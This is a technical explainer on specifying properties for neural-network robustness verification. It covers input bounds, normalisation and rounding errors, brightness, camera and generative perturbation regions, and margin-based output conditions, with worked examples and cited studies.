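Suppose a colour value is 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, the radius is 8/255, the mean is 0.4914 and the standard deviation is 0.2470. On the scale from 0 to 1, the value is 0.784 and its bounds are 0.753 and 0.816. After normalisation, the bounds are about 1.059 and 1.313. The radius is now 0.127 because dividing by 0.2470 multiplies every distance by about four.

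Each of the following mistakes produces bounds that a verifier may accept without complaint:

| How someone computed the bounds | Bounds for the network | Stored values covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.059 to 1.313 | 192 to 208 |
| Normalised x0, then added and subtracted 8/255 | 1.155 to 1.217 | 199 to 201 |
| Divided by 0.2023 instead of 0.2470 | 1.293 to 1.603 | 207 to 226 |
| Normalised, then clipped to 0 and 1 | 1.059 to 1 | none |

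Adding the radius after normalisation gives a real radius of just under 2 grey levels instead of 8. The resulting proof is still correct, but it establishes a much weaker claim than its author intended.

Using the wrong standard deviation is a plausible mistake, because different programs use different constants for the same data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives 0.2023 for the first colour channel of CIFAR-10, while other code uses 0.2470. If the bounds use a different constant from the one used to train the network, the box both moves and changes size. In this case, it no longer contains the reference value of 200.

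The worst of these mistakes is clipping the bounds after normalisation instead of before it. After normalisation, the valid range for this colour is −1.99 to 2.06, so cutting the upper bound down to 1 puts it below the lower bound. No input satisfies both bounds, so there is no counterexample, and a verifier can correctly return "unsat", the same answer it gives when it proves robustness.

The right order is to write the bounds in physical units and then normalise them, as DNNV's documentation does in its example for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. There, a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes a range from −0.3035 to −0.2986. These normalised numbers would be hard to check if written directly.

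The alternative is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* does this so that its radii apply to the original pixel values. The bounds then stay between 0 and 1, one radius applies to all three colour channels, and a counterexample is already a viewable image. Normalisation only subtracts and divides by constants, so it adds little work for a verifier.

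This means editing the network file, and the added layer has to match what the deployed program does. Some people instead merge the constants into the weights of the next layer, which takes more care because many image networks pad the edges of the picture with zeros. Zero stands for the average colour after normalisation but for black in the original values, so a merge that ignores this changes the results near the edges. A separate layer is safer if the verifier accepts it.

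### Whole-number pixels

A box contains every real number between its bounds, but stored pixel values are whole numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on attacks, also treats pixels as real numbers while searching, then rounds the result to whole numbers.

A proof is unaffected, since the box contains every stored image within the radius. But a counterexample may have a pixel at 200.4, and rounding it to 200 can remove the misclassification. Bu and colleagues found that 29 of 35 attack methods could have this problem. They also ran 20 attack tools, and the success rate of eight fell by more than 50 percentage points after the images were converted back to whole numbers. These tools were attacks rather than verifiers, but a verifier's counterexample can fail in the same way.

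The simplest check is to round the counterexample to stored values and run the classifier again. If x0 is a stored image and ε is a whole number of grey levels, the rounded image stays in the box. If it is still misclassified, the property fails for stored images too. If it is classified correctly, some other stored image in the box may still be misclassified. When rounding undoes the attack, the 2016 paper changes one pixel at a time until the attack works again, and it reports that this search never failed.

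A radius that is not a whole number of steps can needlessly make a claim fail because of inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the two features of the running example can only be multiples of 0.1. At a radius of 0.16, the verifier may return the counterexample (0.74, 0.56), which rounds to (0.7, 0.6). The network misclassifies the rounded input, but that input is 0.2 away from x0 and so outside the ball. The storable inputs inside the ball have x1 at 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 and x2 at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. All nine also lie in the ball of radius 0.1, where the claim is proved. The claim at 0.16 therefore holds for every input that can occur, although it is false over the real numbers.

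The customary MNIST radius of 0.1 has this defect because it equals 25.5 grey levels. A radius of 25/255 covers the same stored images but excludes the extra half level at each end, where a counterexample could not be a stored image.

One could instead restrict the verifier to whole numbers, but that is unlikely to make verification easier. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) studies a related problem, in which the network itself computes with whole numbers, and proves that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard problems are generally believed to be harder than NP-complete ones.

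### Rounding the bounds outward

Most bounds have no short decimal form, so the numbers in a query are rounded. Rounding to the nearest value can cut off part of the ball. For example, the lower bound of 1.059 in the table above is rounded up from the exact value of 1.05887. A query with 1.059 leaves out every image in which this colour value is 192, so a proof would not cover these images, although they can be exactly on the edge of the ball.

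Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, here to 1.058 and 1.313, fixes this. The box is then slightly larger than the ball, so a proof still covers the whole ball. A counterexample could fall outside the ball, but measuring its distance from x0 will show whether it does.

A computer's own arithmetic can have the same effect. In the running example, the lower bound on x2 is 0.4 − 0.1, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives as 0.30000000000000004. Moving each computed bound outward by a tiny amount removes the error. (This protects only the bounds; rounding inside the network is a separate matter.)

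### Feature order

Queries identify features by position, so the bounds must follow the order in which the network file takes its inputs. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the inputs are named X0, X1, X2 and so on, so the running example's x1 is X0 and its x2 is X1. Swapping the two features by mistake gives a box around (0.4, 0.9), where the network predicts class 2.

Colour images allow another error, because programs order the colour values differently. Some store all the values of one colour before the next, while others store the three colours of each pixel together. In a CIFAR-10 image, counting from 0, the green value of the top left pixel is at position 1,024 in the first arrangement and position 1 in the second. Both lists have 3,072 numbers, so a verifier cannot detect the mix-up and will check a box around a scrambled picture.

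Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB makes the order easier to see. Roy and colleagues describe how a query declares the shape of the input, so X[0,2] means the value in row 0, column 2. An index with too few or too many positions is an error. But the names in a query need not match those in the network file, so swapping rows and columns in a square image still goes undetected.

A short test catches most of these mistakes before the verifier runs. Setting ε to zero when generating the bounds shrinks the box to a single input. The network file's logits for that input should match the complete classifier's logits for the original image, apart from small rounding differences. If they don't, the order, scale or normalisation is wrong. This test can't detect a wrong radius, but converting a few of the real bounds back to grey levels can. For a value of 200 and a radius of 8/255, the bounds should be 192 and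 208.

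## Regions that a single radius does not describe

The l-infinity ball lets every feature change by up to the same amount, independently of the others. Many real changes affect features together, as when a cloud darkens a whole picture or a slight turn of the camera shifts every edge sideways. A verifier still requires a lower and an upper bound on each input, so the person writing the property has to express such a change as a box, which often includes inputs the change can't produce or omits some that it can.

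### Different radii for different features

The bounds on one feature can be wider than those on another. Suppose that in the running example the first instrument is accurate to within 0.02 and the second only to within 0.2. The bounds are then:

```
0.88 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.92
0.20 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.60
```

A single radius would have to be 0.2 to cover the second instrument's error, and the claim is false at that radius. The claim is true with a separate radius for each instrument, because even at the worst corner, (0.88, 0.60), class 0 scores 1.04 and the other two classes score 0.96. The box with separate radii contains exactly the inputs that the measurement error can produce.

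A feature that must not change gets the same number for both bounds. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, write A for the set of features that may change:

```
x0_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + ε     for every i in A
x_i = x0_i                    for every other i
```

They use such boxes to find out which features a prediction depends on. In their example, a network trained on breast cancer data takes nine features, and ε is 0.6. The method frees one feature at a time and keeps it free if the verifier can still prove that the class stays the same. The first five features and the eighth stay free. The sixth returns to its original value because freeing it gives a counterexample, and the seventh and ninth return to theirs because the verifier runs out of time. The result is a proof that the class stays the same when the six free features change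 together and the other three stay fixed.

The claims for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, range from one free pixel to all 150,528 input values. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a random seed determines which pixels are free. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 18 of these claims. They are a good way to vary the difficulty for a verifier, but a proof for one random pixel is of little practical use because it covers a fault in that camera pixel and not in any of the other 50,175.

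### The largest robust box

The bounds of the region can also be computed from the network. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) defines a robust box as maximal if widening any side would include a counterexample. In the running example, raising x1 or lowering x2 only favors class 0. The box with x1 from 0.76 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.55 is therefore robust, even though it allows x2 to fall by 0.4 and the robustness radius is only 0.15.

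MaRVeL starts with a box containing only x0 and widens it in small steps. At each step, an exact verifier returns the inputs in the box where the reference label's lead is smallest. The gradients at those inputs show which sides can move further. If the verifier finds a counterexample, MaRVeL returns to the last proved box and freezes the sides whose expansion brought the counterexample into the box. It stops when every side is frozen or the box has almost stopped growing.

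On a small MNIST network, MaRVeL's boxes had an average side length of 0.196, compared with 0.073 for the largest uniform box that the same verifier could prove. Two older methods for non-uniform boxes reached only 0.027 and 0.026. Much of MaRVeL's advantage over them comes from its more exact verifier, since their verifier could prove a uniform box of only 0.024. The more exact verification is slower, and MaRVeL took 42 minutes per image, compared with about half a minute for the older methods. All the boxes are proved robust, but they may not be maximal, because the experiments used shortcuts that the proof of maximality does not cover.

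A maximal box can also be very lopsided. In a two-feature example from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, the reference input is (0.075, 0.93), and the final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature. That feature can rise by 0.80 but fall by only 0.01, so the box would not cover an instrument error of 0.02 in either direction. Such boxes help find the directions in which a network is fragile, but they don't replace radii derived from the application.

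### Brightness and contrast

Brightening a picture adds the same number b to every pixel. Bounds on the separate pixels cannot express this, because they let one pixel brighten while its neighbour darkens. The solution is to put a layer in front of the network that computes all the pixels from one new input, and to put the bounds on that input. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, do this for brightness and for contrast, where μ is a fixed average grey value:

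```
brightness:  x_i = x0_i + b              −β ≤ b ≤ β
contrast:    x_i = μ + c·(x0_i − μ)      1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ
```

The verifier's input is again a network and a box, so it needs no new features. In the running example, a brightness change leaves x1 − x2 at 0.5, so class 0 keeps its lead of 0.3 over class 1. Its lead over class 2 is at least 0.5 for every b from −0.4 to 0.1, the limits beyond which a feature leaves the valid range. For a contrast change with μ = 0.5, class 0 remains the predicted class until c falls to 0.4.

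For brightness, one extended network serves every image, since the original pixels remain inputs. They can have their own bounds, so brightness and noise can vary together. Contrast multiplies c by the pixel values, and most verifiers handle only linear operations in such a layer. The pixel values therefore have to be constants, which means building a new network for each image and leaving noise out. (Contrast and brightness could still vary together, because the formula stays linear in b and c.)

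Elboher and colleagues studied an Airbus prototype that sorts objects seen from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLU units, takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. They ran Marabou on the correctly classified images. The contrast results cover all 1,145 images, and the other results cover the 1,097 whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

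| Change allowed | Proved | Violated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05, with brightness, β = 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |

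(For noise, the last column is the remainder, because the published counts leave out single queries that timed out.)

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. At equal sizes, it had to be at least as sensitive to noise as to brightness, because the noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1. Comparing unequal sizes is more informative. Noise of up to 0.1 could change the classification of at least 829 images, while brightness changes of up to 0.5 could do so for 139. They find the greater sensitivity to noise somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day.

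That reassurance depends on how well adding one constant to every pixel represents a change in lighting. A real change also casts shadows, which darken only part of the image. The formula also does not clip pixel values. If b is 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1.3, but a real camera would record 1. The proof then covers an image that cannot occur and does not cover the one the camera would record. A few more ReLU units in the added layer would do the clipping, since min(1, v) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − v).

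### Camera movement

When a camera moves, each pixel changes in its own way, and there may be no simple formula for a layer to compute. Each pixel's bounds can instead be the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. MetaRoom, a benchmark for recognising indoor objects, does this for a robot's camera that shifts slightly along one axis or turns slightly about another. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the images are 32 by 56 pixels, projected from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, and the networks choose between 20 labels.

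The resulting box contains every image that the movement produces, but also many others. For example, suppose a camera faces a white wall with a black vertical line one pixel wide, and turns until the line has moved over by one pixel. The pixel the line leaves lightens as much as the pixel it enters darkens, so their values always add up to 1. But each value runs from 0 to 1, so the box also contains an image in which both pixels are black and the line is twice as wide, and one in which both are white and the line has disappeared.

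A proof over this box is valid for the movement, because the box contains every image on the path. A violation may be spurious, because the box also contains images that no movement produces. In the running example, as the brightness change b goes from −0.4 to 0.1, x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. The box with these bounds contains (0.5, 0.5), which the classifier assigns to class 1. But every brightness change leaves the two features 0.5 apart, so that input cannot occur, and the claim about brightness is true.

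Splitting the movement into two shorter pieces, each with its own box, allows a proof that a single box could not give. With b from −0.4 to −0.15, x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.25. With b from −0.15 to 0.1, x1 is at least 0.75 and x2 is at most 0.5. In both boxes x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.25, and the classifier chooses class 0 everywhere. Ladner and colleagues note that a single query can contain several boxes.

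MetaRoom keeps its boxes small by using tiny movements. Kaulen and colleagues give a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples, far less than a working robot's camera will move. They do not state whether the pixel bounds are calculated over the whole movement or taken from a finite number of camera positions. If they are taken from a finite number of positions, a pixel can go beyond its recorded range between two of them. The box would then miss some real images, and a proof would not cover the whole movement.

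### Changes learned from examples

Fog is harder still, because its effect on a pixel depends on how far away the object is. One approach is to train a generative network to imitate this effect. The network takes an image and a few latent numbers that control the change, and returns the altered image. Connecting its output to the classifier's input forms a single network. The verification property then fixes the original image and bounds the latent numbers.

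The distribution-shift benchmark applies this approach to MNIST digits under shear, which slants them. Kaulen and colleagues explain that another network estimates the average shift for the image, and the region is a ball around that estimate. The combined network has 792 inputs, which is consistent with 784 fixed pixels and eight latent numbers. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) also covers fog on CIFAR-10. Its experiments raise the latent radius in steps of 0.02 until the verifier cannot prove or disprove the claim within 20 minutes.

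A latent radius has no physical unit, so someone has to look at the generated images to learn how many degrees of slant a radius of 0.02 allows. The proof also covers only what the generator can produce. If its fog is too thin or too even, real fog lies outside the region. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and recommends inspecting both the changes the generator has learned and the counterexamples.

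Some generators have inputs with a physical meaning. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator placed before the network produces these images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers for the surroundings. The network is a controller, but the construction would be the same for a classifier. An engineer can choose the ranges for distance and heading error in ordinary units. The two latent numbers still have to account for everything else that might appear in the images.

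### Reworded sentences

Text classifiers usually work on an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from the sentence. The safeNLP benchmark puts its bounds on these numbers, since words can't be changed by 0.01 as pixel values can. One of its two classifiers recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns unsafe medical advice from chatbots. According to Kaulen and colleagues, variants of each sentence in the class to be recognised were made by changing characters and words or by having a language model reword it. The bounds are the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The benchmark uses 1,080 of these boxes.

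Few points in such a box correspond to a sentence, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of readable length. A verifier's counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no corresponding sentence for a person to read and judge. A sentence with a different meaning could also fall in the box, and the claim would then require the classifier to give it the wrong class.

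The box can also be too small. Suppose someone builds it from 100 random rewordings. A new rewording falls within the range of any one coordinate with probability 99/101, or about 98%. If the 30 coordinates were independent, it would fall within all 30 ranges only 55% of the time. Real coordinates are probably related, which would raise this figure, but a proof for the box still would not cover every rewording. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the network that computes the embeddings.

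### Choosing a region

Choosing between these methods requires comparing the specified set of inputs with the intended set and checking whether the specified set includes unintended inputs, omits intended ones, or both.

| The set written down is | Example | A proof covers | A violation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as the set meant | separate tolerances for two instruments | everything meant | real |
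| larger | exact pixel ranges over a camera movement | everything meant | possibly spurious |
| smaller | one chosen pixel, when any pixel might fail | part of what is meant | real |
| larger in some places and smaller in others | a box around reworded sentences | only the overlap | possibly spurious |

For a safety claim, it is better for the set to be too large than too small. If the verifier then returns counterexamples that cannot occur, one can split the region or add a layer that ties the features together. A set that is too small is still good enough for finding faults, since every violation in it is real. Nobody can list every foggy version of an image or every rewording of a sentence, but one can test the region on new examples that were not used to build it. For text, this means writing new variants of a sentence, computing their embeddings and counting how many fall inside the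 box.

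## Writing the condition that the class stays on top

The bounds define which inputs a robustness claim covers. The claim also requires that the argmax of the outputs stay equal to c. Verifiers generally take output conditions as linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of the outputs with a fixed number, so whoever writes the property must express the argmax condition in that form.

Class c has the highest logit exactly when it beats every other class, one at a time. With K classes there are K − 1 comparisons, and each requires one margin to be positive:

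```
m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0     for every class j other than c
```

In the running example, c is class 0 and the margins are:

```
m_1 = (2·h1 + h2) − (h1 + h2 + 0.2) = h1 − 0.2
m_2 = (2·h1 + h2) − 2·h2            = 2·h1 − h2
```

At x0 the margins are 0.3 and 0.7. The unit h2 does not appear in the first margin because it adds the same amount to both logits, so it does not affect which of the two classes has the higher logit.

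### The margins as a matrix

Each margin is a weighted sum of the logits, with weight 1 for class c, −1 for class j and 0 for the rest. If e_j stands for the row of numbers with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the weights are e_c − e_j. Stacking these rows gives a matrix C, and C·f(x) is the list of all the margins. In the running example:

```
C = | 1  −1   0 |     class 0 against class 1
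    | 1   0  −1 |     class 0 against class 2
```

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use a version of C with K rows, including one for class c itself. That row contains only zeros, so its margin is always 0. They call an input verifiably robust when every margin has a lower bound above 0. The zero row can never meet this condition, so a program that uses their matrix has to skip that row.

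The last layer of a classifier is usually linear too. It computes f = W·h + b, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer, so the margins are (C·W)·h + C·b. In the running example:

```
W = | 2  1 |     b = | 0   |     C·W = | 1   0 |     C·b = | −0.2 |
    | 1  1 |         | 0.2 |           | 2  −1 |           |  0   |
    | 0  2 |         | 0   |
```

The rows of the result are again h1 − 0.2 and 2·h1 − h2. One can therefore replace the last layer with a linear layer with weights C·W and constants C·b. The new network outputs the margins directly, and the claim is that they are all positive. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, call this step eliding the last layer. It has become routine, and both *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and *On Using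 Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) include it. The new layer depends on the reference label c, so each label needs its own version.

### Why separate logit ranges are not enough

It is tempting to compute a range for each logit and check that the range for class c lies above the others. At radius 0.1, h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic, which works out each range from the ranges of the values that feed into it, then gives:

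```
y0:  0.7 to 1.9
y1:  0.6 to 1.4
y2:  0.2 to 1.0
```

The ranges overlap, so they don't prove the claim. Bounding the margins with the same ranges for h1 and h2 does prove it, because h1 − 0.2 is at least 0.1, as before, and 2·h1 − h2 is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

The lowest value of y0 assumes that h1 is 0.3, while the highest value of y1 assumes that h1 is 0.7, and no input gives both. Computing the ranges more accurately doesn't solve this, since even the exact ranges overlap:

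| Method at radius 0.1 | Lower bound on m_1 | Lower bound on m_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit ranges from interval arithmetic | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Exact logit ranges | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Margins from interval arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exact minimum of each margin | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose a hidden unit can move by r in either direction from the middle of its range, and has weight a in the logit of class c and weight b in the logit of class j. With separate ranges for the two logits, the unit lowers the bound on the margin by (|a| + |b|)·r. With the folded layer, it lowers the bound by |a − b|·r, which is never larger. The unit h2 has weight 1 in both y0 and y1, so it lowers the bound by 0.4 with separate ranges and by 0 with the folded layer.

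In the running example, the claim is true at radii below 0.15. Separate ranges from interval arithmetic prove it only below 0.03, and the folded margins prove it below 0.12. The gap between 0.12 and 0.15 comes from the hidden layer, where interval arithmetic still combines the lowest value of h1 with the highest value of h2, although no input in the ball produces both.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a continuous classifier is robust over the ball, with c as the only top class, if and only if every other class's logit minus that of c has a maximum below 0. Exact bounds on these differences are therefore enough to decide robustness, but they take a lot of computation. Bounds that are faster to compute can fail to prove robustness even when it holds. In one of the paper's small examples, the competing class's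 logit is always at least 0.3 below the reference label's, but bounds computed layer by layer show only that it is at most 0.6 above.

### One minimisation for each rival

The claim requires every margin to be positive at every input in the box. It splits into K − 1 separate problems, one for each rival class, and each problem is to find the lowest value of one margin over the box. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, set up verification this way for networks that multiply values together instead of using ReLU. The claim is proved if the minimum is above 0 for every rival. A verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because any lower bound above 0 is enough.

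In the running example at radius 0.16, the minimum of m_1 is −0.02 and the minimum of m_2 is 0.06, so class 1 can overtake class 0 but class 2 cannot. The verifier that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe bounds only the smallest difference over all rivals, which is enough to settle the claim. Separate minima for each rival are more useful for diagnosing a failure.

MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reports them separately. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks choose between five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In the example, the network advises weak right, and the speeds of both aircraft may vary by about 8%. The verifier proves that neither left turn can win, but it cannot rule out strong right or clear of conflict. When the engineer splits the other aircraft's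 speed range in half, the verifier proves the whole claim for both halves. (MathWorks attributes the inconclusive result to overlapping output ranges, but overlap alone does not prevent a proof if a verifier bounds the margins.)

A proof needs all K − 1 minimisations to succeed, which means nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The work grows slightly more slowly than the number of rivals, because the verifier can reuse the bounds on the earlier layers. It can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample for any rival.

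### Ties

At radius 0.15 in the running example, the corner (0.75, 0.55) gives the logits 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The margin over class 1 is exactly 0 there and positive everywhere else in the ball. The robustness claim is therefore false if the condition is m_1 > 0 and true if it is m_1 ≥ 0.

Published definitions differ on whether ties are allowed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the strict inequality, and Mao and colleagues require a unique highest-scoring class. Gowal and colleagues require only that f_j − f_c be at most 0, which allows a tie.

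The program that uses the network has a tie rule too. Many argmax functions return the first of the highest classes, in which case class 0 wins the tie at the corner. The exact condition for such a program is:

```
m_j(x) > 0     for every class j numbered below c
m_j(x) ≥ 0     for every class j numbered above c
```

This makes the claim true at 0.15, but only because of how the classes are numbered. If classes 0 and 1 swapped numbers, the claim would be false for the same network.

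The strict inequality is the safer choice because a proof then holds under any tie rule. The non-strict version also holds, for every label and at every radius, for a broken network that gives every class a logit of 0 on every input. The choice rarely affects the result for most working networks, since the lowest margin over a ball is seldom exactly 0. Ties are more likely when a network uses integer arithmetic.

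### Requiring a positive lead

A margin can be positive but tiny, and then a small numerical difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the deployed program's could reverse it. One way to guard against this is to require a minimum lead τ:

```
f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ τ     for every class j other than c
```

In the folded layer, this means subtracting τ from each entry of C·b and requiring the outputs to be at least 0. In the running example, requiring a lead of 0.02 reduces the largest radius at which the claim holds from just under 0.15 to 0.14.

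τ should come from an estimate of the numerical error. If each logit in the deployed program can differ from the verified value by at most r, a margin can differ by at most 2r, so τ has to exceed 2r. A round number such as 0.01 means little without such an estimate, because the scale of the logits is arbitrary. Multiplying every weight and constant in the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't change the predicted class for any input.

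### Probabilities, single outputs and lowest scores

If a network file ends in softmax, the simplest solution is to remove that layer and verify the logits, which have the same order as the softmax outputs. Casadio and colleagues replaced softmax, which Marabou could not handle, with a function that limits every output to between −100 and 100. This also keeps the order, except that it can create ties, since logits of 120 and 150 both become 100.

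Some systems act only when the network is confident enough, so they need the probability of class c to be at least some threshold η. This condition, which is strong classification robustness, guarantees that c is on top only when η is above 0.5. One can write it without softmax, because the probability depends only on the margins:

```
p_c(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j(x)))

p_c(x) ≥ η   exactly when   Σ_j e^(−m_j(x)) ≤ (1 − η)/η
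```

The sum runs over the K − 1 rivals. The exponentials make the condition nonlinear, but one linear condition is sufficient for it and another is necessary. The threshold is met if every margin is at least ln((K − 1)·η/(1 − η)), and it is not met if any margin is below ln(η/(1 − η)). For three classes and η = 0.52, these limits are 0.77 and 0.08, and the exact formula is needed when the smallest margin lies between them. With two classes the limits coincide, so a single linear inequality is exact.

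Many classifiers with two classes have only one output z. They choose the positive class when z is above 0 and the negative class otherwise, so the whole condition is one inequality, z > 0 for the positive class or z < 0 for the negative class. The program may also convert z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and act only above some threshold. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to z > 2.2. If the network file already contains the sigmoid, the output is always positive, so the condition "output > 0" can be proved for any network at any radius. The output should then be compared with 0.5 instead.

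In other networks the lowest score wins. The original ACAS Xu networks are the best-known case, because their outputs act as costs and the system chooses the advisory with the smallest one. The condition then needs the opposite sign:

```
f_j(x) − f_c(x) > 0     for every class j other than c
```

If someone sets c to the correct advisory but forgets to change the sign, the claim fails at x0 itself and the mistake is obvious. The mistake is harder to notice if they also choose c by taking the highest score, because the claim is then about the worst advisory, and a proof shows that it stays the worst. People who convert these networks for other software may reverse the sign of the outputs, so it helps to first run the actual file on an input with a known answer.

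### Excluding only the dangerous classes

Some misclassifications matter much more than others. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) studies two small networks that look for faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. Each network handles one type of fault and has four classes, one for no fault and three for levels of urgency. Checking the usual condition takes three Marabou queries per input, one for each rival class. In one counterexample, the network classified a fault of the lowest urgency as one of the middle level. Ground staff would still get a warning, but they would get none if the network missed the fault.

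Longuet and colleagues therefore counted the results again, treating the three levels of urgency as a single class. All the robustness rates improved. The networks had seemed very sensitive to a change of more than 2% in the strength of the signal, but most of that sensitivity concerned the urgency, and they remained quite good at detecting that there was a fault. (The rates apply to boxes built from ten altered copies of each signal, which may miss some of the changes that the real disturbance can cause.)

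The simplest way to exclude dangerous classes is to keep only their rows of C. If class 2 is the only dangerous mistake in the running example, the condition is 2·h1 − h2 > 0, which holds at every radius below 0.175. This condition is weaker than the full claim but still stricter than safety requires. At radius 0.18, the corner (0.72, 0.58) gives the logits 0.58, 0.64 and 0.60. Class 2 has a higher logit than class 0 there but a lower one than class 1, so the network does not make the dangerous mistake. Class 2 cannot have the highest logit at any radius below 0.2.

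The exact condition is that some safe class beats each dangerous class d at every input:

```
max over safe classes i of (f_i(x) − f_d(x)) > 0     for every dangerous class d
```

This condition does not split into separate margins, because different safe classes may beat the dangerous one at different inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) addresses the same difficulty in networks that have several extra classes for declining to answer. Either the correct class or one of these extra classes has to beat every wrong class. The paper's verification method exchanges the order of the minimum and the maximum, which gives an easier condition to check that is sufficient but not necessary. In its simplest form, this means choosing one safe class and proving that it beats the dangerous one throughout the box. In the running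 example, class 1 does this for every radius below 0.2.

A targeted condition suits a system when people can say in advance which mistakes are harmless. It is a poor choice if nobody has checked how the rest of the system uses the output. For example, a wrong urgency level is harmless only if someone looks at every warning.

### Allowing several plausible classes

A satellite picture of a road through farmland can reasonably be labeled "highway" or "annual crop". Leino and Fredrikson (*Relaxing Local Robustness*, 2021) argue that it may not matter if an attacker can switch the classifier's output between such labels, as long as the attacker cannot cause an arbitrary mistake.

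An obvious way to allow this is to require that the set of the k highest-scoring classes stay the same, in any order. Every class in the set must then beat every class outside it, which takes k·(K − k) margins, or 475 for the top five of 100 classes. But this condition can fail even when the usual claim holds. Suppose the logits are 5.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and each can change by 0.2. The top class stays on top, but the other two can swap places, which changes the set of the top two.

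Leino and Fredrikson therefore require only that the set of top k classes stay the same for at least one k up to a chosen limit. Since k = 1 is allowed, every input that satisfies the usual claim also satisfies this one. Their formula lets k vary from one input in the ball to another, but their explanation and proof use one k for the whole ball. In the running example at radius 0.16, class 1 can overtake class 0, but class 2 stays at least 0.06 below class 0 and 0.08 below class 1. The top two classes are therefore always 0 and 1, so the relaxed claim holds with a limit of two.

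This could still group classes that have nothing to do with each other. A stricter version, affinity robustness, also requires the stable set to lie within a group of classes that someone has approved in advance. Leino and Fredrikson tested both versions on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 larger categories:

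| Images | What the proof allows | Proved and correct | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one class only | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | mixing with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | mixing with highway, river and two kinds of crop | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | any stable set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | one class only | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | mixing within a category | 32.3% | 59.9% |
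| CIFAR-100 | any stable set of up to five | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The experiments bounded how fast the logits can change and used a radius of 0.141 in straight-line distance, so the figures are not comparable with results for l-infinity boxes. Much of the improvement is automatic, because a weaker condition is easier to satisfy and a set of three labels is more likely to include the correct one. Some evidence suggests that the training also helped. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five classes gave an ordinary one-class guarantee for 5% of the images that the standard network could not certify.

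The relaxed sets were often sensible. The standard EuroSAT network failed to certify 39% of the highway images, and the network trained for sets of up to three classes certified 72% of the images that failed. Many of these sets combined "highway" with something else visible in the picture, such as crops or houses. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified sets lay within one of the larger categories, even though the training had not used the categories. The approved groups are still useful for the other 22%, and defining them requires deciding which confusions are acceptable before seeing the results.

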